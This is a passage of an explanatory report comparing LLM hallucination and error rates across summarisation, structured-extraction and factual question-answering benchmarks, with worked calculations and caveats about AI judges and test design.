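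FaithBench also allows a rough check on the original leaderboard. Its annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries of the hard passages, or about 25 summaries. Those passages came from the leaderboard's own set of about 1,000 documents, so even if GPT-4o had summarised all the others perfectly, its true rate would have been about 2.5%, compared with the 1.5% Vectara published. Because the detector flagged so few summaries on the easy test, it can't have raised many false alarms, so its main fault there was missing errors. On the new test, where it flags a tenth or more of some models' summaries, it could be missing errors or raising false alarms.

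### A judge with worked examples

Tamber and colleagues tried to build a better grader, an AI judge called FaithJudge. To grade a summary, it uses the article and other models' summaries of the same article, with human annotators' marks and explanations of what they objected to. The team tested it on FaithBench by hiding the human labels for one summary and giving it the other nine summaries with their labels.

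With the annotated examples, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on clear FaithBench cases, compared with at most 69% without them. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones. It was inconsistent on benign additions, flagging 34 of 84. People must first annotate several summaries of each article, so a company can't use FaithJudge on a new contract without that preparation.

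FaithJudge gives much higher rates than Vectara's original board for the same models:

| Model | Vectara's original test | FaithJudge, hard FaithBench articles | FaithJudge, other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 29% (21 of 72) | 7% (10 of 150) |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.8% | 35% (25 of 72) | 8% (12 of 150) |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 40% (29 of 72) | 10% (15 of 150) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 39% (28 of 72) | 15% (22 of 150) |

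The "other articles" come from RAGTruth, an earlier collection of annotated outputs. They are not a fair sample either, because Tamber and colleagues dropped the easiest sources, those on which none of the older models had hallucinated. The true rates for ordinary short articles probably lay between the first column and the last.

In this test, answering questions from supplied passages was safer than summarising. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 1 bad response in 139 on that task, and GPT-4o gave 7. Writing a description of a business from a table of data was riskier for most of the models, and Llama 3.1 8B went wrong on 77 of 150. All three tasks include the source in the prompt, so error rates clearly vary even when the model has the source.

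The measured hallucination rate also depends on which model is the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models grade the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash across all the tasks. o3-mini found hallucinations in 52 of them (10%), Llama 4 Maverick in 71 (14%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash, grading its own responses, in 31 (6%). FACTS Grounding, another benchmark of answers based on documents, uses three AI judges to limit the bias of models towards their own responses.

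FaithBench and FaithJudge tested models that developers have long since replaced, so their rates don't show how often current models add unsupported claims. Their results for detectors are probably less out of date, but neither tested HHEM-2.3, the version now in use, which may be much more accurate than earlier versions.

### Summaries of clinical trials

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested models on specialised documents instead of general articles, using public registry records of 200 completed trials of treatments for cancer, mental illness and type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every trial three times, once each for doctors, patients and the organisations that pay for treatment, producing 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and to say when data were missing.

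One annotator graded 51 of the outputs on six qualities, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The outputs did worst at avoiding unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, which means at least 45% of them got the lowest mark. They did better on factual accuracy, which covered figures such as effect sizes and percentages, averaging 2.29, and on the handling of statistical claims, averaging 2.73.

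The sample is small and nobody checked the annotator's standards, so it can't support a precise rate. The task also makes additions more likely. Williams wanted the doctors' summaries to represent side effects and dosing accurately, yet none of the seven fields he supplied was specifically for either. Patients need technical terms explained, which can require information that isn't in the source. A business that asks for a summary "for customers" or "for the board" is making the same kind of request, so part of the output will be open-ended generation even though the job is called summarising.

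Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with an automated detector, which estimated how strongly the trial record supported each sentence. Its scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's marks for unsupported claims (−0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Williams suggests that a medically plausible addition can pass because nothing in the record contradicts it. When he added related research abstracts to the prompt, the share of sentences that the detector rated as supported rose by 1.3 percentage points. That gain is statistically significant, but it was measured with a detector that failed to identify the main problem, unsupported claims.

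### What a hallucination rate leaves out

None of these rates reflects how serious an error is. On Vectara's leaderboard, a summary with a wrong middle name counts the same as one with a wrong drug dose.

The larger gap is that detectors such as HHEM don't measure omission. They check only whether the article supports what the summary says. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a program that copied out part of the text would have no hallucinations. Vectara's 20% limit rules out copying the whole article but not its first paragraph. Vectara originally asked for "the core pieces of information" but dropped that phrase from its new instructions.

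Ignoring omissions affects the ranking of models as well as their rates. A model that makes only a few safe statements has fewer chances to be wrong than one that writes more complete summaries. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, the large reasoning models wrote the most complete summaries, but such models did poorly on Vectara's new test. A company that chooses a model by hallucination rate alone may get summaries with fewer invented clauses but more omissions.

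## Tests of information extraction and normalisation

Extraction fits Voss's rule even better than summarising does, since the answer is usually short and a program can check it against an answer key. Yet published scores range from perfect to zero. Good models match specialists on clear questions about a few pages of text. They do much worse when they have to write very long lists, link several values, or work out which of several similar figures the user wants.

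### From page to checked record

Suppose the company with the supplier contract also receives 5,000 invoices and wants twelve fields from each, such as the invoice number, the due date and the total. Software first turns each page into text. For a scan, this means optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies the letters in an image, although many models can now read the image directly. The model then receives the text and the schema, which usually includes a short description of each field, such as "the date payment is due, not the date of issue". It replies in a format such as JSON, which labels each value so that other programs can read it. Finally, ordinary code checks the reply and can reject a due date that isn't a date or a total that doesn't match the sum of the lines, but it can't detect that the model has entered the date of issue as the due date.

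Extraction works best on documents that all look alike. In *Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task*, Wang and Shen (2025) generated 400 Chinese documents, such as insurance forms and travel records, each listing 10 to 30 people with their identity numbers. They tried to extract every name and number using a small language model with various tools for reading the files. The best combinations scored 100% on Word, Excel and PDF files. On images, the best combination using OCR scored 99.7%, and a model that read the image directly scored 99.9%.

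In the perfect runs, the model located the right cells in a table and ordinary code copied the numbers, which fits Voss's advice to use ordinary code wherever that is enough. When the model wrote out the names and numbers itself, scores ranged from about 77% to 99%, and each document took more than 13 seconds instead of less than two. Two combinations of tool and method scored zero on one type of file. The results show that the tools around a model can matter as much as the model. They are also a best case, because the test pages were clean and computer-generated, with only two fields to find.

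Those scores, like most in this field, are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the returned values that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the values in the document that the system returned correctly. If a document holds 100 values and a system returns 80, of which 76 are correct, its precision is 95% and its recall is 76%. F1 is twice the number of correct values divided by the sum of the number returned and the number in the document, which here is 2 × 76/(80 + 100), or 84%.

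### Valid format, wrong values

A reply can pass every format check and still be wrong. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) measured correct format and correct content separately. They tested 22 open models, plus GPT-4o for comparison, on 995 invented workplace emails, such as sick-leave requests and IT support tickets. The schemas were small, with five to about ten labels each. The five prompting strategies differed in whether the prompt included the schema and an example, and in whether software forced the output into JSON or into the exact schema by blocking, at each step, any token that would break the format.

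The two best strategies both put the schema and an example in the prompt, and one of them also enforced the schema. These are the totals for all models:

| Result | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with every value right | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Emails with no usable output | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

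Enforcement almost eliminated unusable output, but slightly fewer emails were fully correct. The number of wrong values probably rose partly because there were more outputs to grade. But GPT-4o also did worse, with errors in 555 of the 995 emails, compared with 473 without enforcement. A model that has to fill every field has more chances to get one wrong.

The top scorers, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B, got every value right in only 52% of the emails, despite an F1 of 96%. The F1 is higher partly because Tenckhoff and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. They counted an email as fully correct only if the wording of every value matched exactly, so some of the failures would not matter to a business.

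### Large schemas and long lists

Three recent benchmarks have confusingly similar names. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues at the software company Contextual AI published the first, *ExtractBench*, in February 2026. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 PDFs of five kinds. People prepared the answer key, which covers 12,867 values.

| Document | Fields in schema | Average pages | Approximate output length in tokens | Usable outputs | Fields passed, worst to best model |
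|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3 | 3,400 | 27 of 30 | 3–18% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 137 | 900 | 40 of 40 | 81–87% |
| Research papers | 16 | 42 | 25,400 | 14 of 36 | 0–49% |
| CVs | 31 | 3 | 3,200 | 26 of 42 | 4–24% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 60 | 24,400 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The row for credit agreements leaves out the two Claude models because a page limit stopped them from loading the files. Ferguson and colleagues counted the files these models couldn't load as failures, which lowers their published average for credit agreements to 56%.

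The results for financial reports are less bad than the score of zero suggests. In 20 of the 42 attempts, the output failed because of stray commas, which ordinary software can often remove. Ferguson and colleagues did not grade the values in those outputs, so the accuracy of those values is unknown. In another 19 attempts, the model returned nothing usable. The task was also hard for people, who spent an average of eight hours on the answer key for each report.

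The pass rates are also strict because a whole list counts as one field, even if it contains a hundred references, and can fail when most of its values are right. This is the main reason sports results scored so badly with the smallest schema.

Schema size therefore explains only part of the pattern. Ferguson and colleagues call it the dominant predictor of failure, but they also conclude that the amount of text the model must write predicts difficulty better. Output length fits the table more closely. Credit agreements are by far the longest documents, but they need the shortest output and had the best results. Research papers need only three more fields than credit agreements, but their long reference lists make the output 28 times as long. The test used one schema for each of five kinds of document, which is too few to settle the question.

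Enforcing the schema reduced the number of usable outputs from 107 to 77 out of 210, largely because the providers' systems rejected complicated schemas, including the one for CVs. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%, but its score on research papers rose from zero to 32%.

LlamaIndex, Voss's employer, published the other two benchmarks. Its own extraction product came first in the July benchmark, *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), with an F1 of 95.6% on 370 business documents. The results for other companies' models are more useful here. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had to produce its whole answer in one go, scored 88% on documents of up to 10 pages and 28% on those of more than 50. Its errors were mostly missing records rather than misread ones. On tables with more than a thousand rows, it scored 1.5%.

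Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88% on the same large tables when working as a coding agent, so it could go back to the document, write small programs and check its results before answering. Opus is also the stronger model, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. Still, models seem to struggle with long lists mainly because they answer in a single pass, which companies can avoid at a higher cost per page.

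*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and hardest of these tests. It uses 100 documents generated by LlamaIndex, which average more than 1,400 values each and include diagrams, special definitions and totals that the system has to calculate. GPT-6 Astra had an average F1 of 96.3% and got 59 documents entirely right, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 93.1% and got 61 right, so a model with a higher average can still leave more documents to correct. These figures don't estimate the error rate on ordinary invoices, because LlamaIndex aimed for documents that few or none of its trial systems could extract perfectly.

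### Extraction checked against people

Comparing models with people is fairer than expecting perfection. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the latest clinic notes of 100 patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of disorders that often scar the lungs. The models answered ten yes-or-no questions about each note, such as whether the patient had been in hospital for a respiratory problem. Three specialists answered the same questions separately and then agreed on an answer key. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was right 97.5% of the time, while the specialists averaged 96.2%. Seven of the 12 models did not differ significantly from the specialists. The comparison slightly favours the specialists because the key came from their discussion.

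Asking the models simple questions worked poorly, so the researchers wrote out what should count as a yes or a no. They refined these rules on ten other notes until the answers were all correct. Even then, the models were generally only 80% to 90% accurate on whether the patient's symptoms had got worse. The notes often contradicted themselves, for instance by recording more coughing in one section and a stable patient in another, so they didn't always give a clear answer.

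Chen and colleagues also asked two of the models to choose among seven types of lung disease. Accuracy fell to 91.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 88.0% for the smaller gpt-oss model. More options make a question harder, but this drop is only weak evidence about categories in general, because the researchers had not refined this prompt separately and were comparing one difficult question with the average of ten, some of them easy.

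Scores were much lower for statistics from medical research. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on the full text of 58 randomised trials and scored them against an answer key prepared by trained staff. For statistical results, precision was between 81% and 95%, but recall ranged from 21% to 76%. Missing fields made up 88% of all errors and wrong values about 10%. In one case, a model gave the size of a control group as 32 instead of 17.

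Many of those omissions came from vague instructions. The answer key included only the measurements that an earlier review had used, and the first prompt didn't specify them. When Li and colleagues told the models which outcomes to look for, Gemini 2.0 Flash's recall for statistics rose from 45% to 76%. Asking the models to review their own work raised recall by about two percentage points on average, so a precise schema seems to improve completeness more than self-review does.

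Newer models still make mistakes on this kind of material. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for 48 details from each of eight papers on repeat knee surgery. Each model got about 85% of the 384 details fully right. The grading was strict, so an average without its range counted as only partly right.

Models can also make the opposite error to omission, filling a field that should be blank. In *From archive to resource* (2026), a model extracted ten fields from 202 old study reports from the drug company Roche, and several fields were nearly perfect. For two fields about anaesthesia, recall was at least 99% but precision was only 72% and 73%, meaning that the model found almost every real mention but also reported some false ones. Those errors might be acceptable in a database used to find relevant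 studies, because someone will read each study anyway, but not in a system that pays invoices automatically.

### Right value, wrong place

A model can copy a number exactly but assign it to the wrong variable. *MetaRigor* (2026) gives an example from a trial of surgery to remove blood clots. The researchers wanted the number of patients who had died within 90 days, but one AI system entered the number who had died in hospital. A check for invented numbers would have missed the error because the figures were genuine.

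In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and an open model, Qwen3-VL, on 52 research papers, with requests for increasingly connected information. A simple request was for the sample size or the country. A harder one was for each group of people together with its size and country. The hardest was for complete records of each factor and the outcome the researchers related it to, with the method, conditions and result.

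When the models read one paper at a time, average F1 scores were between 45% and 62% for single items, between 20% and 30% for linked items, and zero for complete records. Part of this decline comes from compounding, since a model with an independent 60% chance of getting each of three items right gets all three right only 22% of the time. But Tan and D'Souza also found many errors in the links themselves. Of 4,430 wrong records linking a factor to an outcome, 688 reversed the two. In a narrower group of 2,403 records, 518 had a real pair but attached it to the wrong method, result or conditions.

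The low scores on simple items are a reason for some caution. The F1 for sample size was only 70%, one person prepared the answer key, and the models could not use tools. The score of zero for complete records probably reflects that demanding set-up more than the ability of a current coding agent. The decline from single to linked items is more convincing because it appears in both models.

AI checking may miss these errors too. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers swapped entries between columns and between rows of a correct table, then asked a language model to review it. The model missed all 40 wrong cells and cited page numbers to support them. The values appeared in the documents, but not under those headings.

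A person can catch a misplaced value by reading the text around it if the system points to the right passage. In LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench*, the best system had an F1 of 85% when it had to give the right value and page, but 46% when it had to mark the exact words.

### Normalisation

Finding the words "within thirty days of receipt" in a document is a different task from converting them to the code the accounts department uses. High extraction scores are weak evidence that a model can do the conversion, because scoring programs often do it themselves. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* converts dates to a single format before comparing them, and the scoring system of Ferguson and colleagues can treat "Inc" and "Incorporated" as the same. This is reasonable for a test of reading, but a payment system might reject a date in the wrong format.

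Ordinary code can normalise dates, but assigning categories takes judgement. Normalisation is a grounded task when the prompt contains the categories and the rules for applying them. The closest test is a group of 14 documents in *ExtractBench Pro* that define their own terms. One is a hotel's list of bookings. Under a rule on page 22, any company booking for 11 or more clients counts as "hosted", whichever form the company used. The schema classes hosted bookings as bought by a business, so a company's booking for 30 clients on a gift form is a business booking.

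LlamaIndex chose the sets of rules that models got wrong most often. GPT-6 Astra still had an average F1 of 99.5% on this group, with 9 of the 14 documents entirely right. Opus 5.5 averaged 98.5%, with 10 entirely right. The best current models can therefore apply unfamiliar rules very well if the rules are written down.

Models tend to word their answers inconsistently when they have no fixed list to choose from. In the lung-disease study, they sometimes wrote "HP" and sometimes "hypersensitivity pneumonitis", and sometimes gave several ranked diagnoses when the researchers wanted one. Chen and colleagues needed extra rules to sort these replies into seven categories. A schema that accepts only one of seven labels would remove this variation and force the model to choose a single diagnosis, but it would not ensure that the diagnosis was correct.

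Normalising to a large outside vocabulary is harder. Standard lists of diagnoses contain tens of thousands of codes, and there are similar lists for products. If the list is not in the prompt, the model has to understand the document, choose the category and then recall its code without looking it up. Because the codes are arbitrary, rare ones are probably the most likely to be wrong. Validation can catch a code that doesn't exist, but it will accept a real code for the wrong disease.

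None of these extraction tests measures how well models remember codes, so high scores on them are no reason to trust a model to recall codes. *From archive to resource* does describe a similar error. When the task was to record which instrument had analysed the blood samples, some wrong answers named a real instrument that the study had not used. It is safer to have ordinary search software find likely codes in the official list and put them in the prompt. The model then only has to choose among them, though it can still fail if the search misses the right one.

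### From wrong fields to wrong documents

If each of an invoice's twelve fields has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, 5.8% of invoices (1 − 0.995¹²) would contain at least one error, or about 292 of the company's 5,000. At the 2.5% error rate of the best model in the lung-disease study, 26% of invoices would contain an error. For documents with 369 fields, 84% would contain an error even at the 0.5% rate.

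The figure of 292 affected invoices is close to the worst case, and it could be much lower if errors cluster on the same invoices. The 5,000 invoices have 60,000 fields, so a 0.5% error rate means 300 wrong fields. Those errors would affect 300 invoices if each were on a different one, but only 25 if every affected invoice had all twelve fields wrong.

*ExtractBench Pro* shows how one mistake can cause many errors in the same document. In a report of shareholdings, a later filing replaces all the earlier tables, and a system that misses this instruction can get 308 of the report's 3,986 fields wrong. The report is one of a group of 22 documents, which average about 5,500 values each. LlamaIndex's best product had an average F1 of 99.7% on this group and got eight of the documents entirely right. If errors at that rate were independent, a document of average length would have almost no chance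 of being error-free. The errors clearly cluster, although the comparison is rough because the documents vary in length.

Errors can also repeat across documents. If a model misreads one supplier's date format, it may get the due date wrong on every invoice from that supplier. The average error rate would not reveal this pattern, and a small random sample might not include any of those invoices.

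Different models can also make the same mistakes, which weakens the common safeguard of having two models extract the same data and comparing their answers. If the models' errors in the knee-surgery study had been independent, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro would both have failed to get about eight of the 384 fields fully right. They both failed on 45, or 12%. (The abstract gives the share of fields that at least one model got fully right as 95%, but the results table gives 88%.) Vivekanantha and colleagues counted 27 fields where the two models gave the same partly right answer, and comparing their answers would not have flagged any of these.

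## Benchmarks of factual answers from memory and from search

When a company asks a model what the law requires before a contract can renew, but attaches no statute, the model has no text to copy from. Under Voss's rule, models should do poorly on such closed-book questions. Actual results vary widely with the difficulty of the questions and how often the model declines to answer. Among leading models in autumn 2026, one answered about 22% of a set of expert-level questions incorrectly and another about 2%, yet their overall scores were nearly equal.

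### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Those figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. Models answer in their own words, without web search or other tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent writes the questions from reliable texts, so people only have to review the questions. Each answer is therefore in some document that the model taking the test doesn't get.

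Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The choice of AI judge probably matters less here than for summaries, because a short answer leaves less room for disagreement. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its graders in August, most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, although averaging several tests can hide a larger change in one of them.

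Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the test, reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, which includes partial answers and refusals.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining costs nothing.

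The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as wrong answers divided by total answers, and then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Those would add up to 142% of the questions. The share of questions that a model gets wrong is

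wrong answers per question = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, that is 0.88 × 46%, or about 40%. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives a net score of 14, which differs from the published 13 only because of rounding.

A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still give far fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and 8 wrong, and declines 2. Its rate is 80%, because it gave wrong answers to 8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right. A second model gets 20 right and 40 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 50%, though it gave five times as many wrong answers.

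### Nearly equal scores from very different models

At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68.4%, and a hallucination rate of 70.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4.3%, and an accuracy of 48.3%. The table converts these results into shares of all questions and adds Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score. Carbon's shares are estimated from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%. The last column deducts 3 points for each wrong answer, as in the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed.

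| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 22.1% | 9.5% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3% | 2.2% | 49.5% | 46 | 42 |

For every hundred questions, Fable gave about 20 more right answers and about 20 more wrong ones than Argon. These cancel out in the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Argon suits a company that would lose more from a wrong answer than it gains from a right one, and Fable suits one that can easily spot and discard wrong answers. But a company choosing Argon would have to answer nearly half of its questions some other way.

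Recalling more facts and declining to answer at the right times are therefore separate abilities. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of recall, because it includes lucky guesses and leaves out questions a model could have answered correctly but declined. Argon might be able to answer many more questions correctly than its 48.3% accuracy suggests.

A model can give fewer wrong answers without giving fewer right ones. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If their accuracy had been identical, Astra would have given about 45% fewer wrong answers.

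Models improved quickly over the year. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was only slightly above zero. Grok 4 was the most accurate model, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, the least capable of Anthropic's 4.5 models, had the lowest hallucination rate. A year later, the best net score was 54, on a new set of questions on which most models score lower than on the old one.

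Newer models have since taken the top places on accuracy, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The accuracy ranking doesn't show how often either model gives a wrong answer.

Developers now have some reason to care about both measures, because Artificial Analysis includes them in its overall ranking of models. Accuracy can earn a model up to 10 points out of 100, and avoiding hallucination up to 5. Argon would earn 9.6 of these 15 points and Fable 8.3, so the formula reduces the incentive to guess, even though it gives accuracy twice the weight.

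### Longer answers with citations

People also ask models for explanations, and then ask follow-up questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests such conversations using 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a court should admit testimony that the defendant had planned to be a thousand miles away. Another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns.

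Outside coding, the model must cite a source for every factual claim. An AI judge then picks out the claims, searches the web and reads the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs. It checks for *reference failures*, where the source doesn't exist or the citation gets a detail such as the year wrong, and *content failures*, where the source doesn't fully support the claim. In one content failure described by Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the questions as time-sensitive, although the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

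Code rarely comes with citations, so the judge checks the whole response instead. It counts the response as a hallucination if any part installs, imports or calls something that does not exist, such as an invented function in a real software library.

The table gives the share of claims or coding responses that failed, averaged over the three turns. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer.

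| Subject | Unit of error | Claude Opus 4.5 from memory | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking from memory | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Claims | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | Claims | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | Claims | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | Responses | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
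| Published average | Mixed | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus with search had the lowest average error rate of any configuration, about 30%, compared with 60% from memory. These averages mix two units of error. With coding excluded, an average of 71% of Opus's claims failed when it answered from memory and 31% when it used search.

Search helped a lot for research papers and medical guidelines. In law it helped Opus much less, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with it. In coding it halved GPT-5.2-thinking's failure rate, but Opus's rose by about three points.

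The judge fails even a true claim if its citation has the wrong page number or the source supports only part of the claim. Without search, a model has to produce exact citations from memory, which is especially hard for little-known papers. The 71% therefore overstates how often Opus was wrong about the subject itself. A wrong citation would still be useless to a lawyer who needs to cite the case.

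The models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, had an average failure rate of 59% without reasoning or search, compared with 72% for GPT-5. Reasoning lowered these rates to 54% and 65%, but more reasoning didn't reliably help, partly because it led to longer answers with more claims to get wrong. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% with low effort, 34% with medium and 26% with high.

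### Real sources that do not support the claim

Search eliminated most invented references. On research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a reference failure fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Content failures fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Even with search, about 46% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims had a correct reference to a real source that didn't fully support them, a figure calculated by subtracting the reference failures from all failed claims.

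The models found many papers as PDFs that they could not open, so they couldn't check the details. Opus cited encyclopedias and similar sources much more often than GPT-5.2-thinking, which more often found research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains GPT-5.2-thinking's higher rate of content failures. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from citing sources that were easier to read.

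Search, as in Google's AI Overviews, brings a question the model would otherwise answer from memory closer to a grounded task, but the model must still find the right document, open it and report it accurately. A user who only checks that each cited source exists would catch about a quarter of Opus's failed claims on research questions and an eighth of GPT-5.2-thinking's, and would have to read the sources to catch the rest.

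### Later turns and obscure facts

In law, research and medicine, failure rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue this happens because a model works from the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes. They found that 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, depending on the model.

Repeated references can't be the whole explanation, because only 10 of Opus's 256 incorrect references were repeated. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since the model playing the user was instructed to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles. Either way, starting a new conversation and pasting in only the verified material would remove the earlier mistakes from the prompt.

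In coding, by contrast, there were fewer failures in later turns. Those conversations tended to start with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function. The drop in failures may be partly because the relevant code was already in the conversation by then, which made the later requests closer to grounded tasks.

Fan and colleagues also tested when models decline to answer, using 350 short questions. Some were about things that don't exist, such as an invented artwork, and others were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist. The models were much more likely to decline when the artwork or research paper was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real item leaves some trace in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. So a model that answers "I don't know" when a company tests it with a made-up supplier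 may still give a confident wrong answer about a real but obscure one.

### How far to trust the judge

To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took them about ten hours. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content. The judge matched their agreed verdicts on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content. An older method that reads only search-result snippets matched them on 81.8%.

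The judge was therefore probably wrong about the content of roughly one claim in eight. If all those mistakes were false alarms, Opus's failure rate on research questions with search would be about 17% instead of 30%, and if they were all missed failures, it would be about 42%. That range is too wide to rank models that are only a few points apart, and 120 claims is a small sample, but errors of this size can't explain a drop from 84% to 30%.

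### Easier questions

Models of the same generation score much higher on other tests. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. A model can hardly score much higher, because about 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are probably wrong. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered only 49% of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory. The two versions of GPT-5 were set up differently, but most of the gap must come from search, because SimpleQA asks for single facts published online.

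LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics, is a harder case for Voss's rule. Models in the GPT-5 family had an error rate of about 1% without searching the web, even though they had no source and wrote far more text than the user supplied. The standard was also more lenient than HalluHard's, since a claim passed if search results supported it, even if the model could not have named the source. At a 1% error rate, an answer with 50 claims would still have a 39% chance of containing an error if errors were independent.

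Choosing hard questions can by itself greatly raise a model's error rate. Suppose a model gets 1% of 900 familiar questions wrong and 40% of 100 obscure ones. Its overall error rate is 4.9%. If the test's designers drop the familiar questions because every good model gets them right, the same model's error rate becomes 40%. Artificial Analysis similarly removed questions that had become too easy for the October version of AA-Omniscience, and it warns that the lower scores do not mean the models got worse. Fan and colleagues likewise based half of their research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

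A rate from such a test applies only to questions of similar difficulty, so a company has to decide which test its questions resemble. A question about a famous national statute is closer to those in LongFact. If the company asks how one small jurisdiction treats automatic renewal in supplier contracts, and wants the cases cited, its question is closer to those in HalluHard.

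## The same models compared across tasks

Gemini 3 Pro added at least one unsupported claim to 13.6% of its summaries on Vectara's harder test, and it answered about 40% of the short questions on AA-Omniscience incorrectly. The difference of about 26 percentage points doesn't show how much safer summarising is than answering from memory, because the two tests measure different kinds of error and the AA-Omniscience questions were hard by design.

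The judges also differ, and how answers are judged can change a rate by as much as the gap between tasks. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 decide whether 320 answers kept to their source documents, using an old and a slightly different new set of instructions. By their published figures, GPT-5 passed about 88% of the answers with the old instructions and 64% with the new ones, while people passed 79%.

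Cheng and colleagues were choosing judges for FACTS, a Google test suite that runs the same models on four kinds of task. Differences in scores between the tasks therefore can't come from the choice of models, though they could still come from the questions and judges, which differ for each part of FACTS.

### The four parts of FACTS

FACTS has about 7,200 questions. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of them and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, runs the models, and AI judges grade the answers.

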